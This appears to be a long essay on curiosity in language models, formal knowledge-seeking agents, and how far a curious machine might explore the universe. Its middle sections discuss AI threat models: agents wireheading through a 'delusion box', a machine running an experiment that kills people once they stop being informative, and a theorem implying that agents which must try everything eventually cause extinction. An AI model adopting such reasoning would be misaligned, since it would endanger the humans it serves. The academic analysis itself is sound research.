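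### Curiosity in current language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explore and ask questions. Pan and Xie (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models did worse than human players. The exception was OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. The humans balanced trying uncertain combinations with pursuing elements that could lead to many others, while the more traditional models relied mainly on uncertainty. Pan and Xie found that the models represented uncertainty early in their internal processing and an element's potential to lead to others later, which may have led the models to decide too soon.

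In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately, using tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards. All the models did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting what they had learned. They were more helpful at exploring, where they could suggest promising candidates from a large set of meaningful options.

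Newer models have overtaken the ones in both studies, so the comparisons are weak evidence of what machines can do now, but some of the weakness remains in newer models. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash on logic problems with missing facts that they could ask for. The models answered correctly when given the facts, but often failed when they had to ask for them, because they didn't seek enough information. They frequently did better when they could spread their questions over several turns instead of asking them all at once.

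Conversations show a similar pattern. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) classes a question as curious, rather than generic, if it brings out gaps in knowledge, hidden assumptions or alternatives. In four sets of conversations, only 17% to 28% of the models' questions were curious. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025) compares models with people from many countries who had posted on Yahoo! Answers. The models' curiosity was closest to that of people in Western countries, and further training to induce curiosity narrowed the gap between models and people by up to 50%. This supports the view that designers can influence how a machine asks questions, although changing the style and topics of its questions is much less than giving it a new final goal.

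*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent with no task and no person to help, unlike all the experiments above. Thirteen copies of the agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each spent 30 hours on a separate simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. Every hour, the island returned to its original state and the agent lost its working memory, except for the notes it had saved.

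The agents climbed hills, built towers, invented versions of basketball and bowling, and ran experiments. Eight reached the island's highest point. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if you throw it mid-jump, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. One agent never climbed a platform, and in 25 consecutive sessions it laid out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents rested, replying with a single full stop to each automatic prompt to continue.

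What the agents learned proved useful later. The researchers gave the same four tasks to the experienced agents and thirteen newcomers. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five blocks in an hour, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. They had no advantage at building a single tall tower, and some did badly because they had written false beliefs in their notes. After the researchers deleted one agent's notes on throwing while jumping, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

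So a machine without an assigned task can spend many hours investigating its surroundings, and the results can be useful in ways nobody planned. It is less clear why these agents explored. Each had a file describing it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. The researchers also ran five agents without the file, but the model had still been trained on human writing, which includes many accounts of people exploring islands. A later machine with different training might not explore its surroundings.

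Amayuelas and colleagues would not yet call such agents curious. They define a curious agent as one that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions through experience, chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and retains what it has learned. They argue that current language-model agents mostly try things at random, since the underlying network stays fixed while in use. The island agents still meet parts of this definition. One of them guessed that thrown objects inherit the thrower's velocity, predicted that a throw made while falling would travel less far, and confirmed it. The agents also used notes to keep such lessons after each hourly reset. To show that an agent acts in order to learn, Amayuelas and colleagues propose offering it actions that are about equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one.

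An agent could pass that test because it expects the information to be useful later. To find out whether it values knowledge as an end, one could offer it a fact that it knows could never affect its decisions, in exchange for a small amount of something else it values. A machine that only calculates the value of information would decline, like the one that keeps its probe at home. A machine that values knowledge for its own sake might accept, but a language model might also accept because it is imitating a curious person.

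## A mathematical model of a machine that seeks only knowledge

To predict what a machine that values knowledge for its own sake would do, we need a way to measure how much it has learned. The most developed proposals come from the theory of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn to get rewards by trial and error. Its best-known ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every environment that a computer program could generate and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI needs somebody to supply the rewards. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaced them with the single goal of exploring the whole world optimally.

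Orseau's first agent worked only in deterministic worlds, where nothing happens by chance. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents a version that also works in worlds with chance events. It learns to predict even the consequences of actions it never takes.

### Measuring what the agent has learned

The agent starts with a list of possible environments, which may be infinitely long. Each environment is a rule that gives the probability of every observation, given what the agent has done so far. The agent also has a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each environment before it has observed anything. Simpler environments usually get higher probabilities. In one common scheme, the probability halves for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes the environment, so an environment whose shortest program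 is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the probability.

When the agent observes something, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | e) = w(ν) · ν(e) / ξ(e)

Here ν is one of the environments, e is the observation, and w(ν) is the probability of ν before the observation. ν(e) is the probability of seeing e if ν is the true environment. ξ(e) is the agent's overall probability of seeing e, which is the average of ν(e) over all the environments, weighted by w(ν). w(ν | e) is the probability of ν after the observation.

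The information gain measures how far the observation has moved the agent's beliefs:

IG(e) = Σ_ν w(ν | e) · log₂[ w(ν | e) / w(ν) ]

The sum runs over all the environments, and the logarithm to base 2 gives an answer in bits. The gain is zero if the observation leaves every probability unchanged, and it is never negative. Since the agent can't know in advance what it will observe, it picks the plan π with the largest expected gain:

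V(π) = Σ_e ξ(e | π) · IG(e)

In this formula, e stands for everything the agent might observe while it follows the plan.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines information gain differently, as a fall in entropy. The entropy of a set of beliefs is Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂[1/w(ν)], which is zero when the agent is certain and grows with its uncertainty. The two definitions agree on average but can disagree about a single observation. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of one of two hypotheses, and a surprising result reduces that to 50%. Its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so on Leike's definition it has lost about half a bit of information. On the first definition it has gained 0.74 bits, because its beliefs have changed a lot. Scientists would probably prefer the first definition, since an anomaly that undermines a favourite theory is often a valuable discovery.

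Unlike the value of information, neither definition depends on whether the knowledge could affect a decision. A knowledge-seeking agent values a bit of information about the inside of a pebble as much as a bit about the laws of physics.

### Why noise attracts a simpler agent

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to a moon having an ocean under its ice and 0.5 to the moon being solid all the way through. A perfect radar scan would show which is true. If the scan shows an ocean, the probability of an ocean rises from 0.5 to 1, and the gain is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The gain is the same if the scan shows that the moon is solid.

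Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin instead. Heads has a probability of one half under both hypotheses, so the result doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the moon, and the information gain is 0.

An entropy-seeking agent, which is the type Orseau proposed first, would value the coin as highly as the scan. It seeks observations that it considers improbable, and it values each one at −log₂ ξ(e). Heads has a probability of one half, so the toss is worth 1 bit. The table compares the two agents' expected values for several actions:

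| Action | Information-seeking agent | Entropy-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect radar scan | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Scan that is right 75% of the time | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Tossing one fair coin | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Tossing 20 fair coins | 0 bits | 20 bits |
| Watching something both hypotheses predict with certainty | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The columns differ by the part of the result that the agent still couldn't predict if it knew which hypothesis was true. A deterministic world has no such part, so the two agents assign the same values. In a world with chance, the entropy-seeking agent ignores the moon and tosses coins. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) confirms that noise distracts this agent from telling environments apart. Orseau said in an interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that the 2011 agent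 might stare at a detuned television forever. He also expected the newer agent to be less single-minded, leaving one source of information to explore elsewhere and returning to it later.

This is the noisy TV problem that designers of curious machines met in practice. Jürgen Schmidhuber's solution was to reward a machine for progress in compression. The machine stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves each time it finds a better description. Television static earns nothing because no description of it is much shorter than the static itself, and a blank screen soon earns nothing because the machine has already compressed it as far as it will go. The reward comes from patterns that the machine has not yet found but is able to learn. (Schmidhuber also hopes that machines with this kind of curiosity would value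 humans.)

Neither information gain nor compression progress rewards noise, but compression progress also rewards a machine for thinking about data it already has. Suppose a machine has stored the first million digits of pi, about 3.3 million bits, without recognising them. If it then realises that a short program can generate them, it saves nearly all of those bits and receives a very large reward, although it has observed nothing new. An ideal knowledge-seeking agent would gain nothing from this insight, because it would already have considered every program and worked out what each one predicts, which no real computer could do. Compression progress, Schmidhuber's measure, is therefore closer to what an actual machine could use, and it gives the machine a reason to do mathematics as well as collect data. Its disadvantage is that the reward depends on the machine's own ability to compress,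 so two machines with the same data might find very different things interesting.

### The limit on how much there is to learn

A knowledge-seeking agent can't expect to learn more than it is uncertain about at the start. The expected gain from each observation equals the expected fall in entropy, so the gains from a long series of observations add up to the starting entropy minus whatever is left at the end. Entropy can't be negative. The total expected gain is therefore at most the entropy of the prior:

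Σ_t E[IG_t] ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) · log₂[1/w(ν)]

For example, an agent that starts with a trillion equally likely hypotheses has an entropy of about 40 bits. On average, it can perform at most 400 experiments with an expected information gain of at least a tenth of a bit each. Doubling the number of initial hypotheses would raise the limit by only ten experiments.

This is an average over all the environments on the list, and the agent may have given the true one very little probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, therefore divide the limit by the prior probability of the true environment. The result can be very large, but it is still finite.

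They use the limit to design an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which seeks rewards but sometimes explores to learn. At each step Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. Its probability of following one is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Since the total expected gain is finite, the probability of exploring falls towards zero, and Inq spends more of its time collecting rewards. In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid with one source of reward, Inq did better than an agent that repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. When the other agent picked a hypothesis that put the reward too far away for it to plan a route, it wandered at random, while Inq always had a reason to visit new squares.

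A pure knowledge seeker would behave differently towards the end. It would run the best remaining experiment even if it expected to learn only a billionth of a bit, because it has no other goal to turn to. The entropy limit restricts how much the agent can learn, but not how much matter and energy it might use to learn it.

The limit disappears if the prior has infinite entropy, which is possible when the list of environments is infinite. The common scheme described above, in which each extra bit of program length halves the probability, has this property. Cohen and colleagues make the probabilities fall slightly faster to keep the entropy finite. Leike notes that with an infinite horizon the total expected gain may not converge. The agent then has trouble choosing between two plans if both have infinite expected gain. It can solve this by giving less weight to later gains or by planning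 only a finite number of steps ahead.

However, infinite entropy doesn't guarantee endless discoveries. The total can be infinite even if each gain is smaller than the last, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The entropy is also an average over all possible environments, and the agent is in only one. If the true environment is deterministic and had a prior probability of one in a million, a good predictor makes only about 20 errors before it learns to predict what it sees. A different environment might allow many more errors, but the number is finite for every environment on the list.

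### Whether the agent could deceive itself

A machine clever enough to explore the universe could probably also tamper with its own sensors. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) represents this ability as a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's inputs. The agent can program the box to replace real observations with any others it likes. The paper examines which of four types of agent would use the box.

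A reward-seeking agent would program the box to report the maximum reward forever. It would start, at the latest, when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%. A goal-seeking agent that aims to make certain observations would have the box display them. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs correctly would use the box to feed itself something monotonous, such as an endless row of zeros, even though this would blind it to the real world.

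A knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box because it wrote the program and already knows what the box will show. Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent might switch the box on a few times to find out how it works, and Ring and Orseau claim only that it will not use the box consistently. They argue for this but don't prove it. Their argument also applies to agents that seek entropy, but these could still be drawn to a real source of noise, unlike agents that seek information gain.

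Orseau suspects that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. Bill Hibbard proposed another way to protect a goal, which is to define it in terms of the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations, much as Omohundro's chess robot aims to win actual games. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem. The agent's model must be accurate, though. Somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. A knowledge seeker avoids part of this difficulty because its designers don't have to specify which things in the world it should care about.

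Ring and Orseau then suppose that the environment can rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now only has to keep its code intact so that the false rewards continue. Under reasonable conditions it behaves just like an agent that wants only to survive, and such an agent stops exploring in some environments. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, and they expect the threat to make it more timid. But staying alive does not bring it new knowledge, so it has to keep exploring. This is some of the clearest formal support for the idea that a machine's goal could decide whether it explores. A reward-seeking machine might stay behind strong defences with its delusion box on, while a knowledge-seeking one would have a reason to leave.

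### Traps and irreversible experiments

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In a trap, the agent observes the same things whatever it does, so it has nothing more to learn. An agent designed only to predict the future correctly might enter a trap, because prediction is easy there.

A machine that avoids traps can still choose to do destructive things. Suppose it can perform nine safe experiments, each of which yields 1 bit. It can also throw a switch that has a 50% chance of destroying the equipment for those experiments. Throwing the switch also yields 1 bit, because the machine learns whether the switch is destructive. The machine can expect to learn 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 bits if it throws the switch first, but it learns all 10 if it throws the switch last. It therefore protects the equipment until it has finished the nine experiments,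 and then throws the switch.

The calculation is the same if the nine experiments need a population of living people and the tenth might kill them. The machine would have a strong reason to keep people alive as long as it could learn more from them than from destroying them. After that, it would have no reason to avoid an experiment that killed them, even one that it expected to yield very little information.

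### Agents that have to try everything

A theorem about reward-seeking agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows another way exploration could be dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best that any agent could get from the same position. This guarantee is demanding, but it doesn't protect the agent from disaster, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still counts as optimal if no agent could do better from there.

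The theorem assumes that the agent's prospects never approach the maximum possible reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven. It also defines an event as accessible, meaning the agent is able to cause it, if some recognisable situation recurs forever and a fixed plan started in that situation would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. The theorem states that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or stops being accessible.

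The proof shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose the agent can always pull a certain lever, but pulls it seven times and then never again. Imagine a second environment exactly like the real one, except that the eighth pull brings the maximum reward forever. All the agent's observations fit both environments, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second, it therefore passes up the maximum reward at every step, and No Heaven ensures that what it gets instead is appreciably worse. That contradicts the guarantee, which covers the second environment too. The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent must pull the lever infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to plans of any length.

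If each attempt at a plan has at least a 10% chance of causing a given event, the chance that 50 attempts all fail to cause it is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

An agent can explore less and less often and still try everything infinitely often. For example, if it explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, it makes about 14 exploratory moves in the first million steps and about 21 in the first billion, and the total grows without limit. Inq and the two other leading agents with guarantees of this kind all satisfy the "try everything" result, even without the No Heaven assumption.

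The title of the paper refers to the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if its destruction stops being accessible, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself. But the theorem applies to any event that could appear in the agent's history of observations, including human extinction. If a machine with this guarantee keeps having recognisable opportunities to carry out a plan with at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, then with probability 1 everyone eventually dies. The machine tries the plan because it can never rule out that the next attempt will bring a permanent reward. It need not be hostile or expect to gain from human deaths.

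Humans escape this conclusion only if the opportunities run out. Humans might be too well protected or too far away, or the machine might lose the power to harm them. The machine might also destroy itself first, since the theorem also applies to its own destruction and doesn't establish which happens sooner.

The theorem gives no date either. If a machine tries a plan with probability 1/*t* at step *t*, and each attempt has a 10% chance of causing extinction, humans still have about a 24% chance of being alive after a million steps and about a 12% chance after a billion. If the universe supports only a finite number of actions, it might end before the theorem's result mattered much.

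### Agents that can stop trying

More importantly, a machine can be highly capable without this guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent, such as AIXI, does whatever has the highest expected reward according to its beliefs, so it may stop exploring when the expected benefit becomes too small. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives no reward until some unknown time, and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a 50% probability to that time never coming and a 25% probability to the second button working from the start. It discounts rewards by 10% per step.

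If the agent never tries the second button, its average discounted reward is 0.5. If it tries it once at the start, there is a 25% chance that it gets 1 forever. Otherwise it misses one reward and goes back to the first button, which leaves it with 0.45. Trying the button is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries the second button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the button will never work is now 102/103, or about 99%. Even if the button would otherwise start working immediately, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the button again. This may be a mistake, because the button might start working at step 200, but the decision is reasonable. An agent with the stronger guarantee would have to keep trying the button.

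Cohen and colleagues think giving up is sensible, given what their theorem implies about the alternative. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could never find out, but he didn't jump. A machine that reasoned this way could leave a dangerous experiment undone even if it had endless opportunities to try it. But it would leave humans alone for the same reason only if its goals gave it something to lose by harming them.

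The theorem doesn't directly cover the pure knowledge seeker either, because it concerns rewards that come from the environment. Its proof relies on the possibility that one more attempt will bring the maximum reward forever. No experiment could bring large information gains forever to an agent whose prior has finite entropy, so the proof doesn't apply to such an agent. Its treatment of humans would depend on what it expected to learn from them and on whether it had safer experiments left to do.

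Cohen and colleagues also propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. It hands over control more often when it expects to gain more information. They prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, provided that it doesn't become ever more far-sighted. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's judgement. They also prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, so a machine built this way would need human guidance at first, but less and less over time.

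## How far a knowledge-seeking machine would explore, and when it would stop

A knowledge-seeking machine runs whichever experiment it expects to learn most from, which may not require travel. It can study distant places using telescopes, laboratories and simulations, so it has a reason to travel only if a spacecraft would let it learn something it couldn't learn by those means.

### What only travel can teach

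A telescope is better than a probe for studying the distant past. Light that has travelled for ten billion years shows a galaxy as it was when the light left, while a probe sent there would find the galaxy much older. A laboratory is better for studying anything that works the same way everywhere. An electron near another star has the same charge as one on Earth, so there is no need to go there to measure it. Simulation is better for slow events whose rules we already know, such as the merger of two galaxies, which would take about a billion years to watch.

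Suppose bacteria live under the ice of a moon in another star system. A telescope can't see through the ice, and no law of physics fixes the order of the bacteria's genes. A simulation of the moon might produce bacteria that could have lived there, but the machine couldn't tell from it which ones do. Something would have to go there and drill through the ice to read the genes.

Travel would also let the machine see more of the universe. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that an observer who stays on Earth will never see anything that is now more than 62.9 billion light years away. An observer in the Virgo cluster, 50 million light years from here, would eventually see about 2.5 billion galaxies that nobody on Earth ever could. Our descendants could see places that are now up to 79.4 billion light years away if they travelled as far as physics allows. But cosmologists expect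 those places to look much like our own surroundings, so a machine that wanted only general facts would learn little from the trip.

### Probes that copy themselves

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation would not need to build a probe for every star if its probes could copy themselves as they spread. As Dick recounts, Tipler and others calculated that a spacefaring civilisation should have filled the galaxy in a few million years, and Tipler concluded that no other civilisation exists because none has visited us.

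The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars. If every probe copies itself once per round, the number of probes doubles each time, and 38 rounds produce enough for every star. A cautious design from 1980 has a 500-tonne copying system that takes 500 years per round, so all the copying would take about 19,000 years. Travel would take far longer, because the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across and crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a slower estimate of between 50 million and a billion years, which is still short compared with the galaxy's age of about ten billion years.

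They then ask what it would take to reach other galaxies. A machine starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and uses the power to mine the planet for material to build more panels, which it puts into orbit around the Sun. Because each batch of panels helps to build the next, it finishes taking Mercury apart after 31 years. The panels then power launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can build copies of itself, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. (A one-gram acorn can already build an oak tree.)

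| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within range | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the panels capture a third of the Sun's output and that the launchers lose half the energy they receive. It includes two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because a speck of dust could destroy a probe at that speed. If the device weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy for these launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years.

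Nobody has built anything like this device, and Armstrong and Sandberg rely on the assumption that engineers will eventually be able to do whatever nature does. They consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they estimate, even leaving our local group of galaxies would be difficult. But the energy figures leave a lot of room for error. Even if the launches took a thousand times as much energy as estimated, a machine with the output of one star could supply it in less than a year, so even a mildly curious machine would find them worthwhile.

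### How much of the universe is still within reach

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies are slipping out of range. Ord calculates that even a signal sent today at the speed of light could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. There are about 20 billion of these, less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. (His total is higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's partly because he counts faint galaxies, and partly because their probes coast and gradually lose speed.)

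About three galaxies leave the reachable region every year, which is one part in five billion of the total. A delay of a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our local group will remain reachable. A machine could therefore reasonably spend its first million years at home doing research if that improved its probes by even a tenth of a percent. Sending nothing out in that time would not show that it lacked curiosity.

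How far the machine explores also depends on whether it wants the knowledge for itself or wants somebody to have it. A probe that travels at nearly the speed of light can report back only from within 8.2 billion light years, a region with about two billion galaxies. At half the speed of light, the limit falls to about 5.5 billion light years. Beyond the limit, a probe can keep learning, but its reports will never reach home. A machine that wants the knowledge for itself therefore has no reason to send probes that far, while one that wants somebody to have it could send them twice as far as the limit at nearly the speed of light, or one and a half times as far at half the speed of light.

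All these limits assume that the energy driving the expansion stays constant, as in the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration stopped for good, there might be no limit on how many galaxies a probe could eventually reach.

### Whether knowledge runs out

Freeman Dyson thought the search for knowledge would never end. According to Scientific American, he argued from Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions unanswered. Mathematics is therefore open-ended, and since the laws of physics are mathematical, Dyson found it plausible that physics is too.

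The last step is doubtful, because a system can have a short and complete set of laws and still leave endless questions to answer. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules a child can learn in a minute. Yet no computer program can tell, for every possible starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Someone who knew all the rules would still never run out of things to find out about the patterns.

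Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, assume that physics can be finished in this sense. They think a million years of technological development should be enough to master the basic laws of nature. That is plausible, since the laws we know are few and each covers an enormous range of events. But a machine could never be certain that it had finished, because a theory might fit every experiment so far and still fail at energies that no accelerator could produce. Some questions may also be permanently out of reach. For example, *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* argues that we are limited in how well we can determine the universe's shape on the largest scales, because we can see only part of it. The machine might therefore stop doing physics because every remaining experiment would take too many resources, as we would also expect from the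 entropy limit on a knowledge-seeking agent.

The machine would take much longer to exhaust history, meaning particular facts such as when a certain star formed and what lived on its planets. The reachable galaxies contain at least 10^21 stars, and the machine could work out very few of these facts from the laws of physics. Storage space may run out first. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a memory made from 10^43 kilograms of matter, spread across a whole supercluster of galaxies, could in practice hold about 10^69 bits. That is only a few bits for each atom in the memory, far too few to record where every atom in the supercluster is. The machine would have to choose what to keep. It would also have to hurry, because evidence disappears whenever a star swallows a planet. Even with perfect telescopes, it could see only the early part of a distant galaxy's history from home, since light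 from later events would never arrive.

A machine seeking mathematical knowledge would eventually stop for lack of energy, with infinitely many theorems still unproved. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the universe will not cool below a certain temperature, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of the computing steps that give off heat.

How far a curious machine would travel depends on what it is curious about. If it wanted to know only the laws of nature, it might finish or get stuck without going far from home. A machine interested in mathematics would want other galaxies mainly as fuel, and it might burn a planet full of bacteria without studying it. Only an interest in history would give it a reason to keep visiting star systems, as far as it could reach.

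### Turning inward

The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced minds would lose interest in outer space. In *The transcension hypothesis*, he compares the universe to both an evolving species and an embryo. Most of what happens in it is unpredictable, but some outcomes are built in, just as identical twins grow up with the same features. One such outcome, he proposes, is that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", computing on ever smaller and denser scales until it reaches what Messerly (2016) calls "a black-hole-like destination" in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*.

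A dense, compact mind can think much faster than one spread between the stars, because a signal takes only about 30 trillionths of a second to cross a computer one centimetre wide but about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The philosopher Clément Vidal, whose work Centauri Dreams describes, adds that there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 10^27 times larger than a person, while a person is about 10^35 times larger than the smallest length that physicists think has any meaning.

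But powers of ten are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. All electrons are alike, so studying a second one adds nothing, whereas there could be much to learn from a second inhabited planet. The comparison with an embryo is also weak. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has shaped their genes over many generations, but we know of only one universe. Smart speculates that black holes might replicate universes, which would mean that universes have generations too, but nobody has observed this.

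A civilisation that turns inward could still send probes outward. A dense computer still needs energy and materials, and launching the probes would take only the energy the Sun emits in a few hours. Armstrong and Sandberg list several motives for expansion other than curiosity. A dissident group might want to escape, and its rulers might send probes ahead to stop it. A civilisation might also spread out to survive a disaster, or to claim territory before a rival does.

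Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020) quotes Smart as calling civilisations that stay in normal space "developmental failures" and saying they are very rare. But even if only one civilisation in a million stayed there, a hundred million civilisations would include a hundred that did, and any one of them could fill a large part of the universe with probes.

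### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues offer a different reason why a capable civilisation might seem inactive, which they call the aestivation hypothesis. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.) On this view, the civilisation first spreads out to secure its resources, then sleeps until the universe is cold enough for it to use them efficiently.

The argument rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

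E = kT ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, so one joule can erase about 4 × 10^22 bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will reach its minimum of around 10^-30 degrees, and one joule will erase about 10^30 times as many bits. The mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the observable universe could today. A computer can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but it still has to correct errors, and erasing them uses energy.

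For sleeping civilisations to explain why we see no aliens, some must have matured long before ours and spread over large regions. They must also be able to stop their own members from waking early and keep newcomers away from their stores, all without being noticed. Sandberg and colleagues think such civilisations would lose little by sleeping, because they would mostly have "seen it all". They add that some automated exploration might continue in the meantime, and the sleepers would receive the results when they wake.

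Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that waiting saves nothing. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder somewhere else. The aestivation argument assumes that the disorder has to go into the background radiation, but today's universe has many other places to put it. A civilisation with a hot rock and a cold one can run an engine on the heat that flows between them, use the engine to clear its memory, and put the disorder into the cold rock. It can do this at any time, because the temperature of the background radiation doesn't matter. Waiting helps only once the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such temperature difference.

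This objection to the original argument seems decisive to me, and it also reverses the conclusion about expansion. Bennett and colleagues show that the cooling background gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize as much matter as possible, including matter that would otherwise be useless to it.

Even without this objection, waiting would suit a machine that studied mathematics better than one that studied the history of the universe. By the time the universe reached its lowest temperature, every galaxy outside the machine's own group would have been out of reach for more than a trillion years. Ord notes that after about two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched the light from those galaxies so much that no instrument could detect it. To learn what had happened in them, a machine would have to collect its observations before it started waiting.

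### What the silence shows

If machines tend to explore, older civilisations should have produced some that have already reached us. The puzzle of why we see none is called the Fermi paradox, and it is harder to explain if probes can travel between galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies if they set out two billion years ago. If they set out five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, the number rises to 388 million.

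The lack of any sign of alien machines could mean either that advanced machines don't want to explore or that there are none. A simple model shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Suppose *n* is the expected number of machine civilisations that arose early enough and near enough to reach us, and a fraction *f* of them expand in a way we would notice. If they arise independently, the chance that we notice none is e^(−nf).

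If such civilisations are rare, with *n* equal to 0.01, the chance of silence is 99.1% when nine in ten of them expand visibly and 99.9% when only one in ten does. We can then learn almost nothing from the silence about what machines want. If *n* is 100, the chance of silence is only about 1 in 22,000 even when one in ten expands visibly. For silence to be at least as likely as not, fewer than one in 140 would have to expand visibly. The silence is therefore good evidence against there being many civilisations of which even a modest share expand visibly. But we can't tell from it whether civilisations are rare or rarely expand visibly, and we have no independent way to estimate *n*.

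We may have seen no other civilisations, or machines built by them, because most have not arisen yet. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox* summarises an argument that advanced life becomes much more common as the universe ages, which would put humanity among the first one percent of civilisations that will ever exist.

Our observations are also subject to a selection effect. If machines had taken the Solar System apart a billion years ago, humans would not have evolved. Any species that can look for other civilizations must live somewhere that nobody has destroyed, however common destruction is elsewhere. We might still see distant machines approaching, but fast ones would give little warning. Ignoring the expansion of space, machines that set out from a billion light years away would be visible for a billion years before they arrived if they travelled at half the speed of light,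 but for only about ten million years at 99% of the speed of light.

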